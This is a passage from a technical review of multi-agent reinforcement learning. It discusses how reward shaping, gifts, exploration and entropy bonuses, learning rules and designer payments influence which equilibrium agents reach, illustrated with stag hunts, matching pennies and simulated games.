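Agents can also influence which equilibrium they reach through actions that none of them takes in the end. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that can give each other part of their reward. In a stag hunt, each agent can add a gift of 10 to either action, which moves that amount from its own reward to the other agent's. These gifts are voluntary, unlike the compulsory transfers that can resolve a social dilemma.

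In a game played once, giving leaves the giver 10 worse off whatever the other agent does. So no agent gives at equilibrium, and the pure equilibria are the same as without gifts. Wang and colleagues proved this for any game with finitely many agents and actions.

In their stag hunt, hunting together gives each agent a reward of 2, and foraging gives 1. Hunting alone gives −2, −6 or −10, depending on the level of risk. They trained pairs of neural-network Q-learners from 1,024 random starts at each level.

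| Payoff for hunting alone | Chance of a hunting partner needed for hunting to pay | Runs ending in joint hunting, no gifts | Runs ending in joint hunting, with gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 75% | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 87.5% | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 91.7% | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifts helped most when hunting was risky. At the lowest risk they seemed to do slight harm, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the extra actions making exploration harder. The difference is less than two standard errors, so it could also be due to chance. The benefit was smaller with more agents. Joint hunting rose from 7.8% to 12.1% with three agents and from 5.1% to 7.4% with four.

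Wang and colleagues also calculated the basins of attraction for agents that follow the exact gradient of their expected reward. Gifts enlarged the basin of joint hunting at all three risk levels, and larger gifts had a larger effect. The researchers attribute this to gifts reducing the risk of hunting. But an agent receives the same gift whether it hunts or forages, so on average gifts don't change which of the two yields more reward.

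A worked example with their learning equations suggests a different explanation. Suppose hunting alone gives a reward of −6, and both agents hunt 80% of the time and add a gift half the time. Hunting scores 0.6 less than foraging, so without gifts the pair would learn to forage. With gifts, half of each agent's attempts score 10 lower, which reduces the average. Hunting without a gift is then 4.88 above the average, and foraging without a gift is 5.48 above it.

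The update multiplies each action's advantage by how often the agent takes that action, which is 40% of the time for hunting without a gift and 10% for foraging without one. The push towards hunting is therefore more than three times as strong as the push towards foraging, even though foraging earns more reward. By the time the agents have nearly stopped giving gifts, they hunt often enough that hunting earns more, and they end up hunting together. The update favours the action that is already more common, so a pair that started out mostly foraging would not benefit.

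The proof covers only games played once. In a repeated game, an agent can make its behaviour depend on whether it has received a gift, which can create new equilibria. In a ten-round version at medium risk, gifts raised joint hunting from 0% to 19.7%, but they may also have changed the equilibria. A gift of 10 is five times the payoff from a joint hunt, so the added reward is not small, although it is temporary.

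### Mistakes in the formula

The cancellation fails if the shaping term and the learning algorithm use different discount factors. *SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) trained agents in a simulated factory with a discount factor of 1 in the shaping term and, in all but one scenario, 0.95 in the learning algorithms. Compared with the correct formula, this mismatch gives an agent an extra 5% of the potential of each state it enters, which acts like an ordinary reward for spending time in states with high potential.

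Ritz and colleagues considered the practical effect of mismatched discount factors negligible because their method also worked in a scenario where the factors matched. That scenario had different rules, so it was not a direct comparison. They also used changes in potential as the entire reward. If such terms cancel exactly, every strategy earns the same total. Their results therefore can't show whether a mismatch would preserve the equilibria of a separate main reward.

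The end of an episode can cause a similar error. If the potential measures closeness to a goal and the episode stops at a time limit, an agent near the goal keeps some of the shaping reward. Setting the final potential to zero solves this, but a potential learned during training won't be zero at the end of the episode unless the designer enforces it.

Rewards written by language models often lack the required form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes generated rewards that leave out the discount correction and sometimes include penalties for standing still. A bonus on every step can reward an agent for delaying the end of an episode. Even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone favours routes that pass it.

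### Potentials that depend on the other agents

Lu and colleagues suggest setting a state's potential to its value at equilibrium, which is the total reward an agent can expect from that state on. In a game with several equilibria, this value depends on which equilibrium the agents are playing. For example, the risky state in Devlin and Kudenko's game is worth 10 to agents that always match and 0 to agents that choose at random. A designer who picks a potential this way is therefore also picking an equilibrium to encourage.

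Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues (2012) point out in *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* that a state can have a high potential under one combination of strategies and a low one under another. Their agent classifies its opponents by whether they tend to stay put or respond to someone else's moves. It treats states in which an opponent follows the agent's lead as the best, and states in which the opponents cooperate without it as the worst.

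Such a potential still cancels if the state includes everything needed to calculate it, such as the opponents' recent moves. If it depends on something outside the state, such as the other agents' current policies or the learner's own estimates, the proof applies only to a larger game that includes this information. Bahrpeyma warns that preserving the solutions of that larger problem does not guarantee preserving those of the original.

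### Weights that change during training

Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that a designer can change the potentials during training and still preserve the equilibria, provided the agent loses the same amount when it leaves a state as it received when it arrived. If a state's potential is 2 when the agent arrives and 3 when it leaves, the agent must lose 2, because the extra 1 would not cancel.

Learning can still break down. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to translate an operator's instructions into weights on five features, such as distance to landmarks and collisions. They used the weighted sum of these features as the potential. In their main task, three agents had to cover three landmarks, and the shaping terms were only about 5% as large as the main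 reward.

| Shaping | Success rate (average of five runs) |
|---|---|
| None | 74.4% |
| New weights every episode | 15.2% |
| Weights fixed within long phases | 84.1% |
| Each update moves the weights 20% of the way to the new values | 86.7% |

Keddouri and colleagues blame both failed cancellation and the replay buffer, which stores the last 5,000 episodes for the agents to learn from. Each stored reward reflects the weights at the time, so the agents learned from thousands of different versions of the reward at once. The weights changed only between episodes, so all the terms within an episode came from the same potential. This makes the replay buffer the likelier cause, but they did not test buffers of different sizes.

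The damage depended on the task and the learning algorithm. With a simpler way of combining the agents' value estimates, changing the weights every episode lowered success only from 80.0% to 75.2%. In a foraging task, even constantly changing weights raised success from 0.1% without shaping to 95.0%.

A single change late in training could also be harmful. Keddouri and colleagues took agents that succeeded 80% of the time and trained them for another 5,000 episodes with one of three new sets of fixed weights. Success fell to 0.5% or less in each case. They report no comparison in which training continued with the old weights, so restarting training may account for part of the drop. It is also unclear from the success rates whether the agents moved to a different equilibrium or failed to reach one.

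### Learned rewards that replace the original

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) replaces the main reward with one that a neural network learns during training. Abboud and Gal prove that the equilibria stay the same if, for each agent and any fixed behaviour of the others, the learned reward ranks all possible courses of play in the same order as the original. The proof assumes that the environment and the other agents' behaviour are deterministic. Equilibria in which agents randomise depend on the size of rewards as well as their order, as the shift in matching pennies showed. The network learns the ranking from short samples, so it matches the original only approximately.

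In the ARMS experiments, 8 to 32 agents walked to goals on a grid and got a new goal each time they arrived. The original reward was 0.01 for each waypoint, and the agents received the accumulated amount every 20 steps. With 16 agents and one standard algorithm, ARMS raised the total original reward during training from about 1,213 to 2,156. But together the trained agents reached only about 0.002 goals per time step, or one goal every two episodes.

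The agents had learned to step back and forth, collecting a small reward about half the time. The original reward already made this possible, because it gave reward for waypoints and never subtracted any. Abboud and Gal describe a feedback loop in which the agents behaved mostly repetitively, the network learned its rewards from that behaviour, and those rewards reinforced it.

Abboud and Gal weakened the loop by raising the exploration coefficient from 0.023 to 0.35. The 16 agents then reached about 0.031 goals per step, or eight per episode, and groups of 32 improved from 0.010 to 0.118. Results for the smaller groups varied widely between evaluation runs, and 8 agents trained with a second algorithm barely improved. They give these goal counts only for agents trained with ARMS, so the figures don't show whether agents trained on the original reward would have oscillated too.

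## How small terms act on the learning process over time

Potential-based shaping has the same effect on a Q-learner as different initial Q-values. Other small influences, such as random errors, entropy bonuses and small payments, can act on every step of learning. Their effects can add up over time or move a group of agents across a boundary that it cannot cross back.

### Rare random errors

Suppose 20 agents play the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3 and 0. In every period, each agent plays against all the others and picks the action that would have earned it the most against their choices in the last period. It therefore hunts if at least 15 of the other 19 hunted. If all the agents hunt, or all forage, they keep doing so.

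Now suppose each agent has a 1% chance in each period of taking the other action by mistake. If five hunters make a mistake at the same time, which happens about once in 730,000 periods, the rest of the group soon gives up hunting. For a group of foragers to start hunting, 16 of them must make a mistake at the same time, which happens about once in 2 × 10²⁸ periods. In the long run the group spends almost all its time foraging, even if it started out hunting.

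An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the group still spends a positive share of its time there as the error rate shrinks towards zero. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) found that ongoing errors drastically reduce the set of equilibria that survive in the long run. In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) found that when errors are very rare, agents in a coordination game typically play one equilibrium almost all the time, even if each agent knows only part of what others have done.

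In a large population playing a game like the stag hunt, the stochastically stable equilibrium is the one with the larger basin of attraction, because more agents must make mistakes at once for the population to leave it. It is also the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning that its action (foraging, in this stag hunt) earns more against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action.

A bonus *b* for hunting moves the boundary between the basins from 75% to (3 − *b*)/4. The long-run outcome changes only if the boundary falls below one half, which requires *b* to be above 1. A bonus of 0.1 can decide the outcome for a population that starts at 74% hunting, but it does not change which equilibrium is stochastically stable.

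Even a bonus above the threshold may have no visible effect during training. With a bonus of 1.1, at least ten of the 20 foragers must err in the same period before the group can start hunting. At an error rate of 1%, that happens less than once in 100 trillion periods, so the group's starting point matters more than stochastic stability over any realistic training run.

### Errors that depend on the situation

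The long-run prediction also depends on how often agents make errors in each state of the population. In *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, Bergin and Lipman (1996) consider a game in which two agents each choose A or B. Each earns 8 if both choose A and 6 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A earns 0 and the other earns 4. In a large population, 40% of agents must err to break up the all-A equilibrium, and 60% must err to break up the all-B equilibrium. If the error rate is the same in every state, the population ends up choosing B, although everyone would earn more with A.

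Agents who already earn 8, the highest payoff in the game, have little reason to experiment. Suppose the error rate is ε in the basin of B and ε to the power *a* in the basin of A. Bergin and Lipman show that in a large population, the prediction switches to A once *a* exceeds 1.5. If agents err 1% of the time in the basin of B, their error rate in the basin of A must be below 0.1%. In the stag hunt, the same calculation requires *a* to exceed 3, so with a 1% error rate in the other basin, hunters would have to err less than once in a million choices.

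Bergin and Lipman prove a general version of this result. If error rates can vary freely between states, small errors can lead to any long-run outcome that was possible without errors, including a group that divides its time between two equilibria in any proportion. This requires the rates to shrink at different speeds. If hunters always erred a tenth as often as foragers, foraging would still be the only stochastically stable outcome, because the difference between 5 and 16 simultaneous errors outweighs any fixed ratio once the error rates are small enough.

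Economists can only guess how people's error rates vary, but the designer of a learning algorithm can read the exploration rule from the code. Some algorithms take a random action at a fixed rate. In others, errors that lose more reward are rarer. In log-linear learning, for example, one agent at a time reconsiders its action, and it is ε times as likely to choose an action that earns 1 less than another.

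In a two-agent stag hunt with ε = 0.1, log-linear learners both forage 98.8% of the time and both hunt 1.0% of the time. A hunting bonus of 0.1 raises joint hunting to 1.6%. As with errors at a fixed rate, hunting becomes more common than foraging only when the bonus exceeds 1.

Other learning rules select a different outcome in the same game. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) discusses a rule that gives each agent a "mood". A content agent usually repeats its last action, and a discontent one acts at random. After a change, an agent is more likely to become content if its reward is high. Under certain conditions, the stochastically stable outcome of this rule is the one with the highest total reward. That outcome is joint hunting in the stag hunt and mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, although mutual cooperation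 is not an equilibrium of that game.

Zhang and colleagues extend such rules to games with many states. One part of their algorithm estimates the total future reward of each combination of actions, and another applies the chosen rule in each state, treating those estimates as payoffs. They prove that the rules keep their selection properties in these games. A designer can therefore change which equilibrium agents favour in the long run by replacing the learning rule, without adding reward.

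### An entropy bonus in the stag hunt

An entropy bonus also makes agents act randomly, but it can eliminate a good outcome outright. Suppose a large population plays the stag hunt and a share *x* hunts, so hunting earns 4*x* − 3 more than foraging. If each agent maximizes its expected reward plus *T* times its entropy, it hunts with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(4*x* − 3)/*T*)). The population is at rest when this probability equals the share that already hunts:

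*x* = 1/(1 + exp(−(4*x* − 3)/*T*)).

A resting point of this kind is a quantal response equilibrium, in which agents take better actions more often but not always. When *T* is zero, the resting point is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The next table gives solutions for several values of *T*.

| Coefficient on entropy (*T*) | Share hunting after a start with all hunters | Starting share above which hunting survives |
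|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.20 | 99.2% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 97.2% | 87% |
| 0.27 | 95.3% | 89% |
| 0.28 | 0.002% | none |

Hunting collapses as *T* rises from 0.27 to 0.28. A higher *T* makes each agent forage slightly more often, which lowers the payoff from hunting for everyone else, so they forage more often too. This feedback dies out while most agents still hunt if *T* is at most about 0.279, but above that value it continues until almost none do.

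Lowering *T* again does not bring hunting back, because the population now has almost no hunters. Even with *T* at zero, hunting spreads only if more than 75% of the population already hunts. The persistence of an effect after a coefficient returns to its earlier value is called hysteresis.

Reversing the collapse would take a bonus about 500 times as large as the one that would have prevented it. With *T* at 0.28, a hunting bonus of 0.004 is enough to keep most of the population hunting. After the collapse, with *T* back at 0.27, the designer would need a temporary bonus of just over 2.

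The entropy term looks small by most measures. At a *T* of 0.27, when 95% of the population hunts, the average agent earns an entropy bonus of about 0.05, compared with payoffs of up to 4. A designer could also trigger the collapse without changing the entropy coefficient, because cutting every payoff by 4% has the same effect on behaviour as raising *T* from 0.27 to 0.281.

The equation describes a large population that changes smoothly. In a small group, hunting could collapse earlier, because at a *T* of 0.27 a chance drop from 95% to below 89% is enough to cause it. As the boundary in the table rises, smaller drops can cause a collapse. This happens well before hunting disappears, which gives a designer some warning. A designer can test for hysteresis in simulation by raising a coefficient and then lowering it again.

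### Temporary exploration with permanent effects

*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) analyses jumps between equilibria for two agents that use a continuous version of Q-learning with an entropy term that rewards exploration. In one experiment, the agents start near joint hunting in a stag hunt. The researchers raise exploration and then reduce it to zero, and the agents end up foraging together. Leonardos and Piliouras find that enough exploration by just one agent leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium whenever both agents prefer the same equilibrium.

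The same cycle of exploration helps when the risk-dominant equilibrium is also the better one. In another of their games, the agents earn 1 each in the worse equilibrium and 1.5 and 1.8 in the better one. Exploration moves them out of the worse equilibrium permanently.

When agents disagree about which equilibrium is better, the one they reach can depend on how each agent's exploration rate changes over time. Leonardos and Piliouras studied a game in which both agents want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome. When they changed one agent's exploration schedule and kept the other's the same, the pair reached a different equilibrium. A designer who knows only the final exploration rates therefore cannot predict the outcome.

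Leonardos and Piliouras also prove that temporary exploration can multiply or divide every agent's reward by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the game. For example, in a stag hunt where hunting together gives each agent 100, foraging gives 1 and hunting alone gives −200, foraging is risk-dominant, so temporary exploration can cut each agent's reward from 100 to 1.

They also simulated a randomly generated game with ten actions per agent, in which any change of action helps both agents or hurts both. Starting from a grid of 100 points, the agents first settled on various outcomes, but after a period of high exploration every run reached the best one. This is a single game, so it does not show how often exploration helps. Experiments with neural-network agents test whether such jumps also occur in larger environments.

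*Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues, 2020) proposes using hysteresis deliberately. In its model, a population chooses between an old, wasteful technology and a new, efficient one. Each technology is worth more the more people use it, but the old one has an extra cost. If a share *x* of the population uses the old technology, the payoff from using it is *x* minus the extra cost, and the payoff from using the new one is 1 − *x*. When everyone uses the old technology, nobody gains by switching alone, even though everyone would be better off if they all switched.

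A central authority then gradually raises *T*. In the example that Leonardos and colleagues plot, use of the old technology declines to 69% and then drops abruptly to 15% when *T* passes the tipping point. The authority can now return *T* to zero. The remaining users then switch as well, and the population stays with the new technology.

According to Leonardos and colleagues, the authority could raise *T* by taxing the payoffs from both technologies at the same rate. Like the 4% cut in the stag hunt, this makes payoffs matter less relative to exploration. Because the tax does not favour the new technology, it could be easier to introduce than a subsidy. It works only on agents who already explore, because an agent with *T* at zero still chooses the technology with the higher payoff after the tax.

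The method works because the new technology is both better and risk-dominant. In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3 and 0, the same treatment would replace joint hunting with foraging. Leonardos and colleagues prove that their result still holds under bounded disturbances to the learning process and when returns to adoption increase more strongly. These proofs cover errors in the model of how people respond, but they are not evidence that people respond this way.

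### Stopping endless cycles in zero-sum games

An entropy term can help agents reach an equilibrium in a zero-sum game, even though the same term can destroy a good equilibrium in a stag hunt. Without the term, if one player in matching pennies shows heads more often, the player trying to match learns to show heads too. The opponent then shifts to tails, and the matcher follows. The players' strategies can keep cycling this way even as their average behaviour over time approaches the equilibrium.

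In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) prove that when agents favour actions with high accumulated rewards in zero-sum games whose equilibrium mixes all the actions, almost every path of learning keeps returning close to its starting point. The proof covers games with several moves and hidden information, such as poker. Averaging the strategies would in principle get around this failure to converge, but averaging many versions of a neural network is difficult.

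Perolat and colleagues add a regularization term that discourages an agent from moving too far from a reference strategy. If an agent takes action *a* with probability π(*a*) and the reference strategy takes it with probability μ(*a*), the agent loses η log(π(*a*)/μ(*a*)), where η is the coefficient. Its opponent gains the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum. When the reference strategy gives every action the same probability, the term acts like an entropy bonus.

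With any positive η, the agents' strategies converge. Perolat and colleagues prove this by showing that a measure of distance from the new equilibrium falls at a rate of at least η times the remaining difference between the current and equilibrium strategies. A small η therefore still stops the cycling, though it may take longer. The added term also shifts the equilibrium, generally by more when η is larger.

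Perolat and colleagues remove the shift by repeatedly re-centring the term. They solve the game with the added term, use the solution as the new reference strategy, and solve it again. The solutions converge to the equilibrium of the original game. One of their examples is a version of matching pennies in which the matcher's reward for matching on tails is 10 instead of 1. Solving the equations for this game gives the following strategies.

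| Regularization | Matcher plays heads | Opponent plays heads |
|---|---|---|
| None (original equilibrium) | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| η = 0.1 | 83.2% | 85.8% |
| η = 0.5 | 76.5% | 89.2% |
| η = 0.5, re-centred once | 85.4% | 86.9% |
| η = 0.5, re-centred twice | 85.3% | 84.6% |

Re-centring lets a designer use a coefficient that is large enough for learning to settle without accepting a permanent shift.

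Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) later made convergence faster in *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*. Their method also updates the reference strategy periodically, but it adds a weak pull towards the first reference strategy and reduces this pull as training goes on. They prove an upper limit on how far the agents' current strategies are from equilibrium, measured by how much the agents could still improve. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving this limit takes twice as many rounds when agents observe exact gradients, compared with four times as many for the previous version. With noisy gradients, it takes 128 times as many, compared with 1,024 for the previous version.

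In large games, an agent usually estimates payoffs from a single sampled playthrough instead of examining every possible one, which is another source of noise. In *On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games*, Masaka, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025) compared unregularized learning with two kinds of regularization under this sampling. They measured exploitability, the total amount the two players could gain by switching to their best replies. Both kinds of regularization made the final strategies more stable and much less exploitable.

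One kind of regularization term was equivalent to the one used by Perolat and colleagues, and the other was designed to add less sampling noise. The original term did as well or better in most of the test games, but the less noisy one consistently did better in Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker. The effect of a regularization term therefore depends on its form as well as its coefficient. The method has also worked at a much larger scale. According to Masaka and colleagues, it is the basis of DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego.

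### Steering agents with payments

A designer who knows which equilibrium the agents should reach can add a reward that leads them to it. In the stag hunt, suppose the designer promises an added reward of 3.1 to any agent that hunts while its partner forages. Hunting now earns 4 if the partner hunts and 3.1 if it doesn't, while foraging earns 3. Hunting is better whatever the partner does, so both agents hunt and the designer never has to give the added reward.

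Monderer and Tennenholtz studied such promises in 2004 under the name *k*-implementation, where *k* is the amount the designer ends up paying. They showed that in games with a single simultaneous move, a designer can make any pure Nash equilibrium weakly dominant with *k* equal to zero, meaning that each agent's target action is at least as good as any other, whatever the other agents do. Only Nash equilibria can be implemented without payment, so the designer would have to keep paying to sustain mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

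Learning agents complicate the analysis because they don't immediately choose the best action. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) assume only that each agent's average regret shrinks towards zero. Regret is how much more an agent would have earned by using the best fixed strategy from the start. Many learning algorithms meet this condition, including some that would reach a bad equilibrium without added payments.

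With the game's rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the payment scheme has two parts:

- An agent receives 1 if it plays its target action and at least one other agent doesn't. This compensates it for the others' failure to cooperate.
- An agent always receives a small bonus α for playing its target action. Compensation alone might leave the target action tied with another, and the bonus breaks the tie.

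Together, the added payments make the target action better than any other by at least α, whatever the other agents do. An agent with an average regret of *r* can therefore play other actions in at most a fraction *r*/α of the rounds. With two agents, the average payment to each is at most α + *r*/α. Raising α makes agents play the target action more reliably but increases the bonus they receive for it. The limit on the average payment is lowest when α is the square root of *r*.

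Suppose total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as it does for many algorithms. Over 10,000 rounds, average regret is 0.01, so the designer sets α to 0.1. Each agent then departs from its target in at most 10% of rounds and receives an average payment of at most 0.2 per round. Over 100 million rounds, α is 0.01, and these limits fall to 1% of rounds and 0.02 per round.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, both the average payment and the distance from the target outcome shrink at least as fast as *T*^(−1/4), where *T* is now the number of rounds. The upper limit on total payments still grows, from 2,000 to 2 million per agent in this example. The payments are also small only on average, because the designer must pay an amount equal to the whole range of the game's rewards when one agent plays its target action and another doesn't.

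No fixed total budget can guarantee success for every number of rounds. The proof by Zhang and colleagues constructs agents that return to a bad equilibrium whenever the payments allow it. To make that equilibrium unattractive for one round, the designer must risk paying more than 0.5 in total, and the agents then act to collect the money. With a budget of 10, the agents deviate from the bad equilibrium for at most 120 rounds in total, however long the game continues. Their regret still grows slowly enough to meet the assumption.

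The guarantee of Zhang and colleagues requires a growing budget because it covers any agents with low regret, including the worst case of agents that drift back to the bad equilibrium as soon as the payments stop. In the stag hunt with an entropy bonus, a temporary hunting bonus could move the population across a boundary, after which hunting would continue without payment. A designer who knows that the agents learn in this way may therefore succeed with a fixed budget.

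Steering becomes harder in games with several moves if the designer sees only the moves that agents make. The designer can learn everything it needs from the actions in a one-move game, but an agent's strategy in a longer game also includes what it would have done in situations that never arose. Payments can still shrink at the rate *T*^(−1/4) with a fixed cap on each payment if the designer sees complete strategies, but no fixed cap works for every game if it sees only the moves played.

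Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with an *n*-player stag hunt in which chance decides who moves and in what order. The designer wants to reward a player for hunting when everyone forages, without also having to give that reward once everyone hunts. The only suitable moment for such a reward occurs about 1/*n* as often as the ordinary situations in which foraging is advantageous, so the reward must exceed about *n*/2 to change the player's choice. With enough players, the required reward exceeds any cap set in advance.

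If the cap can grow in proportion to *T*^(1/8), steering works again, but the proven rate slows to *T*^(−1/8). Halving the upper bound on average payments then takes 256 times as many rounds, rather than 16 times. The designer must also know the game and an upper bound on the agents' regret. If agents randomise in the target equilibrium, payments that shrink on average may not be enough, and the designer may also have to recommend actions.

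## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents in simulated games

The calculations so far apply to games simple enough to solve. Researchers have also trained agents in larger games, such as video games and simulated foraging. They change only one number in the reward and compare how the trained agents behave.

### Sudden and gradual changes

An early example used Pong, in which two players each move a paddle and try to hit a ball past the other. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents that saw only the screen. Each learned separately by deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network instead of a table of estimates. A player that missed the ball always lost 1. The researchers varied the reward for scoring from 1, which makes the game purely competitive, to −1, which makes both players lose whenever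 either misses.

| Reward for scoring | Paddle hits per rally | Frames before the next serve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.5 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.7 | 393 |

When the reward changed from −0.5 to −0.75, the average rally became 66 times as long. The agents learned to keep the ball in play almost indefinitely by moving to the upper edge of the screen and hitting it back and forth horizontally. At the edge, a random exploratory action can move a paddle in only one direction, and the agents moved back on the next step. They reached this arrangement only some of the time, so rally lengths varied widely. At −0.75, the standard deviation was 535, more than the average.

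Serving changed at a different point. The player that has just scored must press a button to restart the game. As the reward for scoring fell towards zero, the agents took longer to press it. At zero and below, they waited about 400 frames until a random action restarted the game. Different behaviours can therefore switch at different values of the same coefficient.

The change that lengthened the rallies was not small. It amounted to a penalty on scoring of between 1.5 and 1.75, compared with an original reward of 1. The exact threshold is also uncertain. The averages come from 10 test games per setting, and these games show how much results vary between games with the same trained agents, but not how much they would vary if the researchers repeated the training. Tampuu and colleagues do not state how many times they trained each pair.

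The threshold may also depend on errors in the learning algorithm. In the competitive game, two equally skilled players should each average a total reward of about zero, but both agents' estimates were about 0.5 in most situations. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that agents with more accurate estimates might start to cooperate at a higher reward for scoring.

Peysakhovich and Lerer later built a version of Pong in which both players earn 1 for every hit, and a player that misses imposes a loss on the other that grows with the length of the rally. When they varied the size of this loss, the agents' payoffs changed quite smoothly. The researchers attribute this to the large number of joint strategies, which range from short, safe rallies to long, risky ones. Payoffs varied less smoothly in two of their other games, where agents either always cooperate or never do.

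An effect can also begin at a sharp threshold and then grow gradually. In *Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated 900 Q-learning agents on a 30-by-30 grid, in groups of one agent and its four neighbours. Contributing lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and gives every group member, including the contributor, *r*. The contributor's net loss is 1 − *r* and the group's net gain is 5*r* − 1, so the game is a social dilemma when *r* is between 0.2 and 1.

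The agents almost never contributed when *r* was below about 0.533. Li and colleagues compared the agents' behaviour at 0.532 and 0.534. At 0.534, some agents had begun to take turns, often contributing in the round after another member had contributed and they had not. Most groups still had no contributors, but cooperation grew as *r* increased further. The researchers describe this transition as continuous in their analysis, but the growth is steep enough that they call it abrupt in their summary. Cooperation rose sharply again near 0.80.

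The payoffs from taking turns explain the lower threshold. An agent that takes turns with one other member earns *r* − 1 in a round when it contributes alone and *r* in the next, when only the other member contributes. With a discount factor of γ, taking turns is better than never contributing when *r* − 1 + γ*r* is positive, which requires *r* to exceed 1/(1 + γ), or 0.526 when γ is 0.9.

Li and colleagues also allow for random actions by the other four members. If agents explore at a rate of ε, half of their exploratory actions happen to match what they would have done anyway, and the threshold becomes

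*r* = 1/(1 + γ(1 − ε/2)⁴).

With their exploration rate of 0.01, this gives a threshold of 0.531, close to the simulated value. Raising the exploration rate to 0.1 would raise the threshold to 0.577, and lowering γ to 0.5 would raise it to 0.671. A designer can therefore move agents across the threshold by changing the learning algorithm without changing the rewards. In a comparison population whose members copied successful neighbours instead of learning from their own rewards, cooperation began only at about 0.96.

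Between the two transitions, agents that mostly contributed alternated with agents that mostly didn't, like the squares of a chessboard. The edges of the grid wrap around, so a grid with an odd number of agents on each side cannot hold a complete chessboard pattern, and its level of cooperation differed from that of even-sided grids. The experiment shows how sharp a threshold can be, but it does not test an auxiliary term, because *r* is part of the main payoff.

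### Exploration and shared networks

In the formula for the public goods game, more exploration makes cooperation harder to start. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) found that exploration also erodes cooperation among agents that share a neural network. Designers often let many agents use one network so that it learns from all their experience at once.

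In the experiment, 900 agents on a grid each played a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 1 and mutual defection paid 0. An agent that defected against a cooperator got 1 + *D*, and the cooperator got −*D*. The researchers varied *D* from 0.10 to 0.40. Each agent saw only its own last action and those of its neighbours.

Weng and Lee used a temperature parameter to control how randomly the agents acted. It has the same immediate effect on the agents' choices as the coefficient on an entropy bonus, although Weng and Lee did not add such a bonus to the reward.

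The temperature started at a different level in each condition and fell gradually during training. The researchers then switched off learning and tested all the populations at a temperature of 0.10. Differences in the results therefore reflect what the network had learned, not how randomly the agents acted during the test.

Average cooperation over 30 runs per setting declined smoothly as either exploration or *D* increased. With *D* at 0.25, it stayed fairly high when the average temperature in the first half of training was at most 0.2, and fell steadily at higher temperatures. A temperature of 0.2 is not a small amount of exploration, since the immediate gain from defecting was only 0.25. Individual populations may have changed abruptly, because the average would still decline smoothly if each run collapsed suddenly at a slightly different temperature.

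Training remained stable, but the network's estimates for cooperating and defecting moved closer together until the agents were nearly indifferent between the two. Weng and Lee argue that a single network cannot represent the conflicting experience of so many agents while they are all exploring. They tested this explanation in two ways.

- They split the population into ten random groups, each with its own network. More exploration then no longer steadily reduced the value of *D* at which cooperation broke down. But these populations cooperated much less to begin with, so the researchers set the bar for cooperation at 15% instead of 55%. The result does not show that a designer would get more cooperation by splitting the network.
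- They gave the network two more inputs, the current temperature and a measure of how far training had progressed. Cooperation then rose slightly with exploration instead of falling. The rewards and learning algorithm were the same, which is good evidence that the damage depended on what the agents could observe.

Cooperation also depended on how the agents were connected. It declined in much the same way on several kinds of network in which each agent had four neighbours. But on a small-world network, which has some long-distance links, it was low at every level of exploration.

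### A bonus that competes with the main reward

An auxiliary term can produce the behaviour it rewards and still make agents worse at their main task. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, built a game resembling Minecraft in which four agents gather materials, make tools and defend themselves against monsters. An agent receives a reward of 1 the first time in an episode that it completes each of 22 achievements, such as placing a table or collecting coal. Its reward also rises or falls by 0.1 for each point of health it gains or loses.

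Ye and colleagues wanted the agents to learn by watching one another, but the agents rarely stayed within view, so the researchers added a bonus for staying close together. Larger bonuses kept the agents closer but reduced the reward they earned from the game itself. The researchers suggest that agents that stay together explore less and collect fewer resources, and that current learning methods don't let them learn enough from one another to make up for this.

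Like a time penalty, a bonus of this kind adds up over an episode. An agent earning 0.01 per step could collect 5 over 500 steps, the same reward as for five achievements. The expert agents that the researchers trained for another experiment averaged about 16 achievements per episode.

Two other changes to the rewards affected how close the agents stayed to each other. When agents gained 1 for attacking another agent and lost 0.5 for being attacked, they moved further apart and completed fewer achievements. When all four agents shared their total reward, they stayed closer together but again completed fewer achievements. The researchers think that sharing made it harder for each agent to learn which of its actions had earned the reward. Performance fell whether the agents moved apart or closer together, so distance alone does not explain the drop.

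The agents gave up some of one reward to get more of another, as a single agent would also do, so these results can be explained without a switch between equilibria. To show that the bonus had selected a different equilibrium, the researchers would have to remove it after training and check whether the agents stayed together.

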